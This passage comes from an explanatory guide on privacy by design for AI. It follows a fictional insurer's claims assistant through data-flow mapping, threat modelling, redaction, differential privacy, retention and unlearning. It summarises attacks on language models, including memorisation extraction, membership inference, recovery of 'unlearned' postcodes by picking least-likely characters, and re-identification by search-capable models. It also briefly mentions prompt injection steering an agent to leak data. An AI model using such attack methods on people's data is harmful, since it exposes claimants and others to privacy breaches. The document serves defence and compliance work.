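The search index holds passages from the file and their embeddings, and researchers have reconstructed text from embeddings. When the insurer deletes a file from the archive, it must delete the index entries too. An index can reveal that it contains a particular document even if it never displays it. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that uses carefully worded questions to find this out.

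Evaluation sets are easy to overlook because they are small. The 300 typical requests that the insurer collected for its pilot may name real claimants. Engineers also have a reason to keep these requests for years, because they need the same ones to compare successive models.

Once the assistant is in use, its prompts contain more than what the handler types. A ten-word question may reach the model with several pages of retrieved passages and the earlier conversation attached, and a log may store all of it. A filter that screens questions and answers adds another flow, particularly if it is a language model run by another company.

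Handlers may also rate or correct answers. If the insurer trains its next model on these corrections, the data go back into development.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software, make data flows less predictable. An agent that books a trip might contact both an airline and a hotel, and send either of them more data about the traveller than it needs. Some agents also keep data from one task to the next. Because an agent chooses its calls while it works, the designer can't list them all in advance, but can list the tools it may call and the data each tool may receive. Technical controls must then enforce that list. Otherwise, instructions hidden in a document could make the agent send data to an unplanned recipient.

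### How the map depends on the source of the model

*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Isabel Barberá, 2025) compares the data flows for three ways of obtaining a language model. Barberá wrote the report for the EDPB's pool of outside experts to support compliance with Articles 25 and 32, and it does not necessarily represent the Board's position.

When a company uses a model through a supplier's interface, the user's text goes to the supplier's servers and the answer comes back the same way. The supplier may log both or reuse them for training, and it may rely on other companies' servers and tools. The customer can map the data flows in its own systems in detail, but needs the supplier's documents and contract to map the rest.

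A company that downloads a model can run it on its own servers or with a cloud host it chooses, so its prompts need not reach the model's developer. The company must then map the hosting, logs and search index itself. The main gap in its map is the original training data, because the company often does not know what that data contained.

A company that trains its own model can map its data flows with the fewest gaps, but the mapping takes the most work. The map starts with the collection of the dataset and covers training, fine-tuning and testing before it gets to the data of the system's users.

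The invented insurer needs parts of two of these maps because it downloads a model and then fine-tunes it, and Barberá covers fine-tuning among the flows for self-trained models. A company that followed only the flows for a downloaded model could leave its own training data off the map.

The report's worked example has a similar omission. A kitchen equipment company plans a customer chatbot that combines a fine-tuned model with a search of customer records. The example lists nine steps, from the user's input to deletion, but leaves out the company's data going into the fine-tuning. The later list of risks does include misclassifying training data as anonymous, so checking a map against a separate list of risks can expose a missing flow.

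### The insurer's map

Suppose the invented insurer fine-tunes the model on 20,000 files without injury claims and combines it with a search index. Its US-owned cloud company stores the data in the EU. The first version of the map has ten flows:

| Flow | Data | Purpose | Holder, place and recipients | Delete when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Archive to cleaning workspace | 20,000 claim files | Prepare training data | Insurer, in the cloud | Staff have checked the cleaned files |
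| 2. Workspace to labelling platform | Redacted files | Write example summaries | Insurer, in the cloud; annotators view them from India | Insurer accepts the summaries |
| 3. Platform to training, validation and test sets | Redacted files with summaries | Train and test the model | Insurer, in the cloud | Insurer replaces the model |
| 4. Training set to model and checkpoints | Weights, perhaps with memorised text | Improve summaries | Insurer, in the cloud | Checkpoints at release; model when replaced |
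| 5. Archive to search index | Passages and embeddings from all 1.2 million files | Find and summarise claims | Insurer, in the cloud; all handlers | Insurer deletes the original file |
| 6. Handler and index to model | Question and retrieved passages | Answer the handler | Insurer, in the cloud | Session ends |
| 7. Model to logs | Questions, passages and answers | Find faults and misuse | Insurer, in the cloud; technical staff | A short fixed period ends |
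| 8. Handlers' corrections to next training set | Corrected answers with questions and passages | Improve the next model | Insurer, in the cloud | Insurer replaces the next model |
| 9. Handlers' requests to evaluation set | 300 typical requests | Compare models | Insurer, in the cloud | Fictional requests replace them |
| 10. Logs to cloud support | Error reports with extracts | Repair faults | Cloud company, possibly outside the EU | Cloud company closes the case |

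Flows 5 and 8 change the design, because each would bring back medical reports that the insurer had excluded from training.

Flow 5 copies the whole archive into an index that every handler can search, so a handler could see medical reports from other people's claims. The insurer should therefore build two indexes. One would contain complete files, each open only to the people handling that claim, and the other would allow searches across claims but leave out injury claims. The drawback is that handlers of injury claims would no longer be able to search for similar cases.

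In flow 8, a corrected answer comes with the passages the model used, so real names and medical details would enter the next training set without the cleaning in flow 1. The insurer should remove this automatic route and record only the type of error, such as "left out earlier water damage". If it needed more examples of that error, staff could write fictional ones or select suitable files and clean them in the usual way.

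### Reading threats off the map with LINDDUN

LINDDUN is a method for finding privacy threats in a system's design. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed it, and the Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* notes that the ISO 27550 standard on privacy engineering includes it. The name is an acronym of its seven types of threat.

The analyst starts with a data flow diagram and considers each flow together with its source and destination. For each type of threat, a catalogue lists more specific conditions and examples to check. The analyst records the plausible threats and the assumptions used to rule out others, then chooses measures against the plausible ones.

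The table applies the method to flow 2, in which annotators in India view redacted files. The definitions follow Liao and colleagues.

| Threat | Meaning | Possible case in flow 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Connecting data to learn more about a person or group | An annotator notices that two claims concern the same house |
| Identifying | Learning who someone is | An annotator recognises a fire from the news |
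| Non-repudiation | Being able to attribute a claim to someone, who then cannot deny it | The platform's log proves which annotator wrote a summary |
| Detecting | Deducing someone's involvement by observation | The existence of a file reveals that a neighbour made a claim |
| Data disclosure | Collecting, storing, using or sharing too much | A scanned letter still shows bank details |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Giving people too little information or control | Claimants do not know that annotators read their files |
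| Non-compliance | Departing from law, standards or good practice | The firm uses a subcontractor that the insurer has not authorised |

Some of these threats need a technical measure, such as checking scanned letters for bank details. Others need a notice to claimants or a change to the contract. The insurer might accept the non-repudiation threat, because it needs the log to investigate misuse.

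Ten flows and seven types of threat make 70 combinations to consider, before the analyst looks at more specific conditions. *PILLAR* (2024) says that LINDDUN often requires substantial manual work, expert input and detailed knowledge of the system. It presents a tool that uses a language model to automate parts of the method and can draw the diagram from a written description. This saves time, but if the description leaves out checkpoints, the diagram probably will too.

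### How well does the method work on AI systems?

Liao and colleagues at KU Leuven and Huawei tested LINDDUN on two designs. Three researchers first applied the ordinary method to a chatbot that answers employees' questions about topics like holiday leave, and found 127 threats. LINDDUN's existing threat types covered many of them well. The main gaps concerned memorisation and intermediate data, such as embeddings and gradients (the values that training software uses to adjust the weights), from which an attacker may be able to recover the original text.

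The team added AI-specific entries to the LINDDUN catalogue and applied it to an assistant made up of several agents. Only nine of the 98 privacy threats they found depended on the new entries, so most were of kinds already covered by LINDDUN. The evidence is limited because the team tested its own extension on only one design and did not measure how many threats it had missed. Two industry practitioners reviewed the results.

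Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026) are more critical of the original LINDDUN method, arguing in *PriMod4AI* that it does not cover attacks on the model itself, such as membership inference. Liao and colleagues place membership inference under LINDDUN's "detecting" category. The disagreement is partly about classification, but it matters in practice because an analyst who has never heard of membership inference is unlikely to think of it when the catalogue just says "detecting".

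*PriMod4AI* adds a catalogue of attacks on models and uses language models to look for threats in each flow. Savaliya and colleagues tried it on a face recognition system with seven flows and a self-driving system with fourteen. It found 77.5% to 85.2% of the pairs of flow and threat type that PILLAR had found and a human analyst had kept, depending on the system and the language model. Two language models agreed on about 78% of the threats in the face recognition system and 72% in the self-driving system.

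These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy. The researchers had no expert list of correct answers, and two models can make the same mistake. For now, such tools are more useful for suggesting threats that a human analyst missed than for deciding that a design is safe.

### What a map cannot show

A map describes what the designers believe the system does, so it may miss a dataset that an engineer copied to a laptop or a new log that a software update switched on. The insurer could test its map by adding a fictional claim containing an unusual phrase, such as the name of a boiler that does not exist, to the archive. After a trial run, it would search its storage, logs and backups for the phrase. If the phrase turned up anywhere not on the map, the insurer would have found a missing flow. It could then delete the claim and search again to see which copies remained.

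A map also cannot show in advance what a language model will write. The arrow from the model to the handler is the same whether the answer is correct, contains an invented illness or includes another claimant's address.

The arrow from the training set to the model also does not show what the model has memorised. A text search of the weights would not find the boiler's name, so the insurer would have to prompt the model and try known extraction attacks. If the model produced the name, that would prove memorisation, but if it did not, a better attack might still recover the name.

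## Which protections can be built into training, and how well do they work?

A developer can protect people by changing the training text, the training procedure or the finished system's answers. Changing the text is the most reliable method, since a model can't reveal a name that wasn't in its training text. But text without names can still identify people, so most projects need more than one of these methods.

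### Redaction and fake names

Redaction removes names, addresses and other identifiers before training. Simple tools look for patterns, such as the format of a phone number. Others use a small model trained to recognise names and places, or give the text to a large language model with instructions on what to remove.

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 100 clinical notes from a Texas children's hospital. Trained staff had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. Pattern matching alone caught 57.4% of them, and two purpose-built tools caught 75.9% and 80.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the language model with the best overall score, caught 96.0%, but about 12% of its redactions matched nothing the staff had marked.

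Some of the language models' extra redactions were correct. The models removed 414 apparent identifiers that the staff had not marked, and an expert reviewed 49 of these and confirmed all 49. A controller that tests its redaction on a hand-checked sample should therefore have a second person or a language model check the sample too.

In one run, 61 of the 211 identifiers that Sonnet 4.6 missed were local to the hospital, such as its abbreviation or a building name. When the researchers added these categories to the instructions, the model caught 48 of the 61. The invented insurer should likewise list its own codes and abbreviations. It can also search each file for the claimant's name and address from its policy database. The tool that caught 75.9% normally uses a list like this, but the researchers withheld it to give every tool the same input.

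If each of the insurer's 20,000 files contained five names and these rates applied to them, a tool that caught 80% of the names would leave 20,000 in the training text, and one that caught 96% would leave 4,000.

Even when redaction removes every direct identifier, the remaining details about a person can still identify them. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, used a language model to write 822 interviews based on facts about real people with public web pages. They removed the direct identifiers and asked other models, most of which could search the web, to name the interviewees. The five strongest set-ups were right 47% to 48% of the time. Wen and Li then masked named entities in a sample of the interviews that models had identified. In 85.3% of the sample, at least one model could still identify the interviewee. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better, halving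 the models' average accuracy.

Most claimants would be harder to find than these interviewees, who had publicised themselves, but a claimant whose house fire was in the local news might not be. The results support replacing real details with fake ones rather than blacking them out. Fake details also help to hide any real name the tool missed, because it looks like another fake one. The insurer must use the same fake name for a person throughout a file, or the model will learn to mix people up.

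### Removing duplicates

Models memorise repeated text more readily, so developers remove extra copies. Software can find exact copies by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each passage. To find near copies, it has to measure how much two passages overlap. In claim files, an email may appear again in every reply, and both drivers' files may contain the same witness statement.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi cite earlier research in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* showing that language models almost never memorise a sequence that occurs only once. Removing duplicates from the training data can therefore reduce memorisation, and it takes little compute. It helps less in fine-tuning, where the model may train on even a unique file several times. It also misses facts that are repeated in different words.

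### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2025) calls the belief that they are inherently private "a common and dangerous misconception". It distinguishes methods that use real records from those that don't. The insurer's staff can invent a burst pipe and write a claim about it without revealing anything about a claimant, but if they fine-tune a model on real claims and have it write new ones, it may produce near-copies.

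*AgentDoxx* shows that synthetic text can still reveal who people are. A model wrote all of its interviews, yet other models could name nearly half of the people they were based on. Wen and Li had told the writing model to hint at identifying details, so a generator designed for privacy should expose fewer people.

The main drawback of fictional claims is that they may lack the odd combinations and bad spelling of real ones, so a model trained on them may do worse on real files.

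### Federated learning

In federated learning, as in the CNIL's example of the hospitals, each participant trains the shared model on its own records, and a central server combines their changes to the model after each round. No organisation has to hold all the records, so a single breach exposes fewer of them.

A model trained with federated learning may still have memorised some of the records, and the model updates that participants send may reveal training text. A federated project therefore needs the same leak tests as any other, and often needs differential privacy as well. Federated learning also gives developers less control. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) points out that developers can't choose which participants' devices are available in each round.

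Federated learning could let several insurers train a shared model without pooling their files. It would not help the hypothetical insurer, which already holds all its files in one archive.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one part of the training data can affect the model. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set of outcomes S:

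Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

- M is the training procedure, including its random choices.
- D is a training set, and D′ is the same set with one unit added or removed. A unit might be one file or all of one person's files.
- S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would complete a sentence with a certain claimant's address.
- Pr is the probability of getting a result in S.
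- ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ. The number e is about 2.718, so ε = 0 allows no difference apart from δ, and ε = 2 allows a factor of about 7.4.
- δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. Developers usually set it below one divided by the number of units.

The limit holds whatever else an attacker knows, so it also applies to membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell members of the training set from other files. *That which we call private* (2019) states that the share of members correctly flagged is at most e^ε times the share of non-members wrongly flagged, plus δ. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most about 7.4% of members (e² × 1%).

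Developers usually achieve differential privacy with a method called DP-SGD, which stands for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It repeats these steps:

1. The software picks a random batch of units.
2. For each unit, it calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust the weights to fit that unit better.
3. It clips the gradients. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the software scales it down to length C, so that no unit can have a larger effect.
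4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ × C.
5. It divides the total by the batch size and adjusts the weights.

A larger σ gives a smaller ε and so a stronger guarantee. Each training step adds to the privacy loss, and the developer calculates the total over the whole run. The noise stays the same size however many units are in the batch, so developers use very large batches to reduce its effect. Google Research's *VaultGemma* lists the drawbacks as less stable training, larger batches and more computation.

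### One customer with four files

A differential privacy guarantee depends on the unit it protects. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) noted in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* that most evaluations of differential privacy in language models used the individual text record as that unit, rather than the person.

Suppose the insurer trained with ε = 2 per file, and one customer had four files. Comparing a training set with all four files to one with none requires applying the formula four times. The factors multiply to e^8, or about 2,981, so the customer's guarantee weakens to about ε = 8, and δ grows too.

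At ε = 8, the rule used for ε = 2 gives a ceiling above 100%, so it sets no limit. A companion rule in *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) requires e^ε times the share of members missed, plus the share of non-members wrongly flagged, to be at least 1 − δ. Ignoring δ, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members must therefore miss at least 0.99 ÷ 2,981, or about 0.03%, of members. The attacker could correctly flag the other 99.97%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection.

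Many developers nevertheless use such values, and Ponomareva and colleagues call an ε below 10 reasonable and one below 1 strong. The formula covers the worst case, in which an attacker knows every other record and has huge computing power, and most real attackers will be much less successful. Training with ε = 8 may therefore still prevent leaks, but the developer can no longer show this from the formula and has to show it with tests.

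The better solution is to protect each person. Ganesh and Charles capped how many examples any one person could contribute, then either added more noise or built batches from randomly chosen people instead of randomly chosen examples. On a model with 350 million parameters, choosing people usually worked better, and both methods beat the model without fine-tuning. Ganesh and Charles also proved that the first method needs much less noise than earlier calculations suggested.

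Even per-claimant protection does not cover people who appear in other people's files. A loss assessor named in 300 claims would get almost no protection from it, so the insurer would still need to replace the names.

### What VaultGemma showed

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained from scratch with differential privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ in *VaultGemma*. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly a page or two of text, rather than to a person or a whole document.

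VaultGemma performed much worse than Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. It answered 11.2% of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3. In a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, VaultGemma scored 39.1% and Gemma 3 scored 61.0%. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues rated VaultGemma as roughly equal to models trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

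VaultGemma's developers found no memorisation when they tested about a million samples of its training data. Diwan and colleagues then ran a harder test on almost 15,000 passages that appear at least five times in a large public text collection. Given the first half of each passage, VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2, a model of about the same size, and 10.9% for a Gemma 2 model twice as large.

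These results are compatible with the guarantee, under which each copy of a repeated sequence counts as a separate unit. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, which by simple multiplication would weaken its guarantee to about ε = 14. Differential privacy therefore works best when the developer has already removed duplicates from the data.

Google called VaultGemma the largest open-weight model trained from the start with differential privacy. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's free software for such training, reports work on models with several billion parameters, but Google used differential privacy only to fine-tune them. That protects the fine-tuning data but not the original training data.

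### Does private fine-tuning make a model less accurate?

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. They then had it write articles and measured the share of correct claims:

| Training | Articles on recent AI topics | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
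| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Differential privacy removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning, and at ε = 8 the model seems to have learned nothing about the AI topics. It made false claims instead of leaving out what it had not learned. A fact also had to recur several times in the training data before a privately trained model learned it.

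Differential privacy can therefore protect confidentiality but reduce accuracy, and both are Article 5 principles. The conflict should be smaller for the hypothetical insurer's assistant, which gets the facts of each claim from its file. It only needs to learn from training the practices that recur in thousands of files, such as mentioning earlier damage. Only testing can confirm this, however, because writing articles from memory is a different task.

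### Output filters

An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it. The EDPS recommends MEMFREE decoding, which stops a model from reproducing long exact sequences from its training data. As the model writes, the software looks up each new sequence in an index of the training text and, if it finds a match, makes the model choose another word.

Filters like this take little compute and need no retraining, but they do not catch paraphrases, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter. The title of the paper that the EDPS cites for MEMFREE states that preventing verbatim output "Gives a False Sense of Privacy".

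Telling a model to protect privacy has similar limits. When Wen and Li gave models this instruction, their average accuracy at naming people fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it in a search, so the name could still end up in a log.

### How the EDPS matches measures to risks

The EDPS's guidance of November 2025 pairs each risk with possible measures. These pairs are the most relevant to training:

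| Risk | Main measures the EDPS suggests |
|---|---|
| Collecting data indiscriminately | Check which types of data are useful; train on a representative sample; anonymise or pseudonymise |
| Answers that disclose training data | Minimise data; make details less precise; add noise; use synthetic data; filter exact copies |
| A breach of stored data | Pseudonymise; encrypt; use synthetic data; require more than a password to log in |
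| Leaks through a software interface | Limit access by role; limit the number of requests; keep logs; carry out security audits |
| Failing to find a person's data | Record the sources and preparation of the data; build search tools; test for memorisation |

The list is a useful starting point, but it has weaknesses. The EDPS assigns the risk of disclosing training data only to the phases after release, although most of the measures it suggests for that risk must be taken before or during training. It describes differential privacy as adding noise to the training data, whereas DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients. It also says synthetic training data will ensure that no real data can be compromised, which is true only if the synthetic data was generated without real records.

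The EDPS leaves each organisation to judge how likely and how serious a risk is, so its guidance does not specify how much redaction or noise is enough.

### How to show that the measures work

A developer should test the exact version of the model it plans to release. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports that models trained on the same data with the same ε and δ can leak very different amounts, depending on other training settings. Sinha (2026) recommended in a talk to privacy engineers, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, defining the attack first and then comparing the model's behaviour before and after protection.

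Tests of whether a model leaks personal data should include attackers who already know something about the person. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details. They tried to recover a named person's email address, city or date of birth. Some of their simulated attackers knew only the name, while others also knew the person's symptoms or had a redacted copy of the record. Even limited knowledge of the context could make the attack much more successful. Insurers may realistically face such attackers, for example a neighbour who knows about a fire and wants to find out the payout.

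*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes testing redacted text by measuring how many people an attacker cannot rule out as the document's subject. Redaction would offer little protection if it left three candidates rather than, say, a million.

Developers can also check a stated ε by planting fictional records in the training data, a form of what *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) calls privacy auditing. Suppose the insurer writes 1,000 fictional claims and includes a random half of them in training. An attack that guesses which claims were used wrongly flags five of the 500 left out (1%) and correctly flags 100 of the 500 used (20%). The second rate is 20 times the first, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the true ε is probably at least 3 and a stated ε of 2 would be doubtful. Because five is a small number, the insurer would need to repeat the test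 to rule out chance, and passing it would not prove the guarantee.

The developer should decide in advance on its thresholds and on what it will do if the model fails to meet them. It should record the redaction tool and its miss rate, the training settings, the differential privacy parameters (ε, δ and the privacy unit), the attacks it tried, and who approved the release. These records can also provide the evidence the EDPB expects for any claim that a model is anonymous.

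### Does "state of the art" already require any of these?

The EDPB's 2020 guidelines suggest that the state of the art is the most effective measure on the market. By that standard, it probably includes competent redaction wherever real names are unnecessary. A controller that relied on pattern matching alone, when other tools caught far more identifiers, would struggle to call its choice state of the art. Removing duplicates is so cheap that a controller would need a good reason to skip it.

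The case for differential privacy is less clear. The US standards agency NIST calls it "a relatively mature technology" but says that a lack of standards makes it harder to adopt. Free software exists and large companies use it, so a developer can hardly argue that the technique is still only research. But the state of the art is only one of the four factors in Article 25, and the loss of accuracy can make differential privacy unsuitable for a given purpose. A developer that fine-tunes a model on sensitive text should therefore try it, or at least record a specific reason for not doing so.

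The case for using federated learning or synthetic data depends even more on the project. The duty of data protection by design would require them only where they reduced a real risk and the system still worked.

### The insurer's choice

The invented insurer has already excluded injury claims and decided on about 20,000 files. It could add these measures, with thresholds it sets in advance:

| Measure | Test before release | Threshold |
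|---|---|---|
| Consistent fake names and other details | Two people and a language model check 500 files | At most 1% of real names missed |
| One file per claimant, without duplicate passages | Search for passages that occur more than once | Only standard wording repeated |
| Fine-tuning with ε = 2 per claimant, as a trial | Planted fictional claims; count of omitted details | No sign that ε is above 2; at most 4% of important details omitted |
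| A check that names and addresses in an answer also appear in the file the handler opened | 1,000 questions, including attempts to extract data | No details from the training files |

Using one file per claimant keeps each claimant's guarantee at ε = 2 and gives the insurer 20,000 units, about the minimum that Ponomareva and colleagues consider necessary for private fine-tuning. The output check suits the assistant better than MEMFREE, which could block a correct quotation if the quoted file were in the training set. The check would also catch names the model made up.

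The private version may well miss its target. The insurer's learning curve predicted a 4% omission rate with ordinary training on 20,000 files, so any increase from the noise would put it over the limit. Raising ε to 4 would raise the upper bound on the attacker's success rate from 7.4% to about 55%. Training on 80,000 files might restore the quality, but it would use data from another 60,000 people.

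In that case, the insurer should fine-tune on the 20,000 files without differential privacy, if the model passes the extraction tests and only claims handlers can use it. The handlers can already search past claims with real names in them, so a leak from the model would tell them little more. Using the extra 60,000 files would certainly intrude on privacy, and would only prevent a small risk. If the insurer wanted to publish the weights or share them with other insurers, it should accept weaker summaries or not release the model, because anyone who received the weights could attack the model for years.

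## How long may data be kept, and can they be removed from a trained model?

Under the principle of storage limitation, a controller may keep identifiable data only for as long as its purpose requires. It may keep them longer only if it uses them solely for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest, with safeguards. The GDPR sets no fixed retention periods, so each controller must choose its own and be able to justify them.

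An AI project needs more than one retention period because its copies of the data serve different purposes. Engineers need a raw export for a few weeks, but may need the cleaned training set for as long as the model is in use. If the hypothetical insurer kept everything for three years, it would be storing thousands of unredacted files that nobody used, but it could not retrain its model if it deleted everything after three months.

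The CNIL's *Taking data protection into account in data collection and management* (2024) recommends separate retention periods for development, maintenance and improvement. The controller should in principle delete the data once developers no longer need them for their daily work. It may keep a selection in separate storage, open to fewer people, for maintenance tasks such as checking the model's performance. Improving the product is a further purpose, which requires its own legal basis and notice to the people concerned. Starting a new development cycle does not justify keeping data indefinitely.

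The insurer could adopt this schedule, in which the periods are invented:

| Item | When to delete | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raw files exported for training | Once staff have checked the cleaned versions, and within 60 days | The originals stay in the claims archive under its own rules |
| Cleaned training set | When the insurer retires the assistant, with a review every year | Retraining requires it |
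| Labels | Example summaries: with their files. Annotators' names: after six months | Names help only to resolve questions about quality |
| Checkpoints | At release | They may contain memorised text, and retraining starts from the downloaded model |
| Test sets | With the training set, or earlier if fictional examples can replace them | The insurer needs the same tests to compare models |
| Logs | After 30 days, unless staff are investigating a fault | Most faults come to light quickly |
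| Final model | When its replacement goes live | If the replacement fails, handlers can use the unmodified model with search |

The CNIL suggests using software that calculates the age of each item and deletes it automatically. It also tells controllers to keep track of extracts, such as a sample an engineer saved elsewhere to study.

### When can a controller keep its training data?

Developers often want to keep training data for audits, bias tests, retraining or compliance with the AI Act. Compliance with the Act is the weakest of these reasons. It requires providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to document their training data, including the source, but they can do this without keeping the data.

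The CNIL accepts longer storage for audits and bias tests if general information, such as statistics about the dataset, would not achieve a similar result. The controller must then keep only the data it needs and protect them more strongly. To test for bias, the insurer might need a few thousand files that represent each group of claimants. The CNIL's *AI and GDPR* adds that longer storage is particularly relevant for datasets that required a large scientific and financial investment.

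The strongest reason to keep training data is that a controller needs everyone else's data to remove one person from a model by retraining it. If the controller deletes the training set immediately, an intruder can't steal it, but the controller loses its most reliable way of removing anyone from the model. Early deletion is clearly better for an anonymous model. The insurer's model may have memorised parts of the claim files, so the insurer has good grounds for keeping the redacted set while the assistant is in use.

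### What must a controller erase or correct?

Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in several situations, for example when the controller no longer needs the data, processed the data unlawfully or has no compelling reason to override an objection. Article 16 gives them a right to have inaccurate data corrected. The controller must act without undue delay and tell the person within a month what it has done. It can extend this period by two months if the requests are complex or numerous.

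A controller may have to erase one copy of a person's data but not another. If a claimant asked the insurer to erase her file, the insurer could keep the original while it needed the file for legal claims, but that reason would not cover the copy in the training set. The insurer would also have to tell its annotation firm to erase any copy the firm held, because Article 19 requires controllers to inform recipients of the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

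The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) applies these rights to the training set and, unless the model is anonymous, to the model as well. For the model, the CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the cost of complying. For example, a developer could in principle refuse to retrain a large language model for a public figure whose official functions it describes correctly. In the CNIL's other example, which is very close to the insurer's case, a person discovers that a model trained on real insurance cases reveals the financial settlement of his claim, and the controller must in principle offer a solution.

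The GDPR only partly supports this balancing. Article 17's list of exceptions does not include the cost of erasure. The CNIL argues that erasure mostly follows from the right to object, which does involve a balance. This argument works when someone objects to lawful training, but it is less convincing if the controller had no right to use the data.

### Retraining all or part of a model

The surest way to remove someone's data is to delete them from the training set and train again. For the insurer, this means repeating the fine-tuning, which costs far less than training a language model from scratch. Doing so would not remove anything the downloaded model had learned about the claimant from the web. Only the original developer could retrain that model, though the insurer could switch to another.

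Even after retraining, it may still be possible to extract the removed data if the old model exists. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on reconstructing unlearned text, cites a 2025 attack by Wu, Pang and colleagues that does this by comparing the models from before and after the removal. The controller should therefore delete the old version and its backups.

Developers can reduce the cost by training in separable parts. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed such a method, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). It works as follows:

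1. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each.
2. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice.
3. When the system is in use, it combines the models' answers, for instance by a vote.
4. To remove a record, the developer returns to the checkpoint from before the model saw it and retrains that one model from there.

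Bourtoule and colleagues found that this method removed data 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of purchases, but only 1.36 times as fast on a harder image recognition task. The models in these tests sorted items into categories, but combining several models' answers is harder when each writes a different summary.

SISA would not suit the insurer. With ten shards, each model would train on only 2,000 of the 20,000 files. Based on the insurer's learning curve, a model trained on 2,000 files would omit about 8.3% of important details, more than double the 4% target. SISA would also save little retraining if the insurer handled requests in batches, because ten requests spread at random would affect six or seven of the ten shards on average. The insurer would also have to keep the checkpoints, which it is scheduled to delete at release.

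### Does approximate unlearning remove the data?

Approximate unlearning changes a trained model's weights without repeating the training. A common method, gradient ascent, reverses the training updates on the data to be forgotten, making the correct answers less likely. Most versions also train on other data to preserve the model's general abilities. Approximate unlearning takes much less computation than retraining a large model, but recent tests suggest that it often hides information instead of removing it.

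Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They fine-tuned two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, until the models had memorised all the data. Then they applied five unlearning methods to a small part of the data and tried to recover it.

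After unlearning by one form of gradient ascent, a model answered questions about the postcodes targeted for removal with nonsense. But unlearning had pushed the right answers to the bottom of the model's ranking. The researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes, on a measure that gives credit for each correct character, by limiting the model's choices to letters and digits and picking the *least* likely character each time. Another method trained the model to reply that it did not know. On the researchers' scale, this seemed to remove 82% of the birth years, but the figure fell to 3% when the model could answer only with a year.

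The postcode test covered five people, so the exact percentage means little. The comparison with retraining is more informative, because a model trained without the forgotten data contained nothing to recover. One of the five methods resisted the simple attack fairly well, but a wider search against it still did better than random guessing. Settings that made recovery harder often damaged the model's other abilities.

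Deeb and Roger (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then asked about others that could not be guessed from the first set. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

Most of these attacks need access to the model's weights or internal probabilities, so a claims handler using an ordinary chat window could not carry them out, but an intruder who copied the model could. The Datenschutzkonferenz requires proof that unlearning has succeeded, and on this evidence a controller would find it hard to provide.

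The easiest option is to suppress outputs with an instruction or a filter, but as Hu and colleagues point out, this leaves the information in the model. The CNIL accepts filters when retraining is disproportionate, provided the controller shows they are effective and hard to get around. It prefers a general rule against producing personal data to a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights. A blacklist is itself a sensitive file, and the gaps it leaves in a model's answers could reveal who is on it.

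### When privacy measures obstruct people's rights

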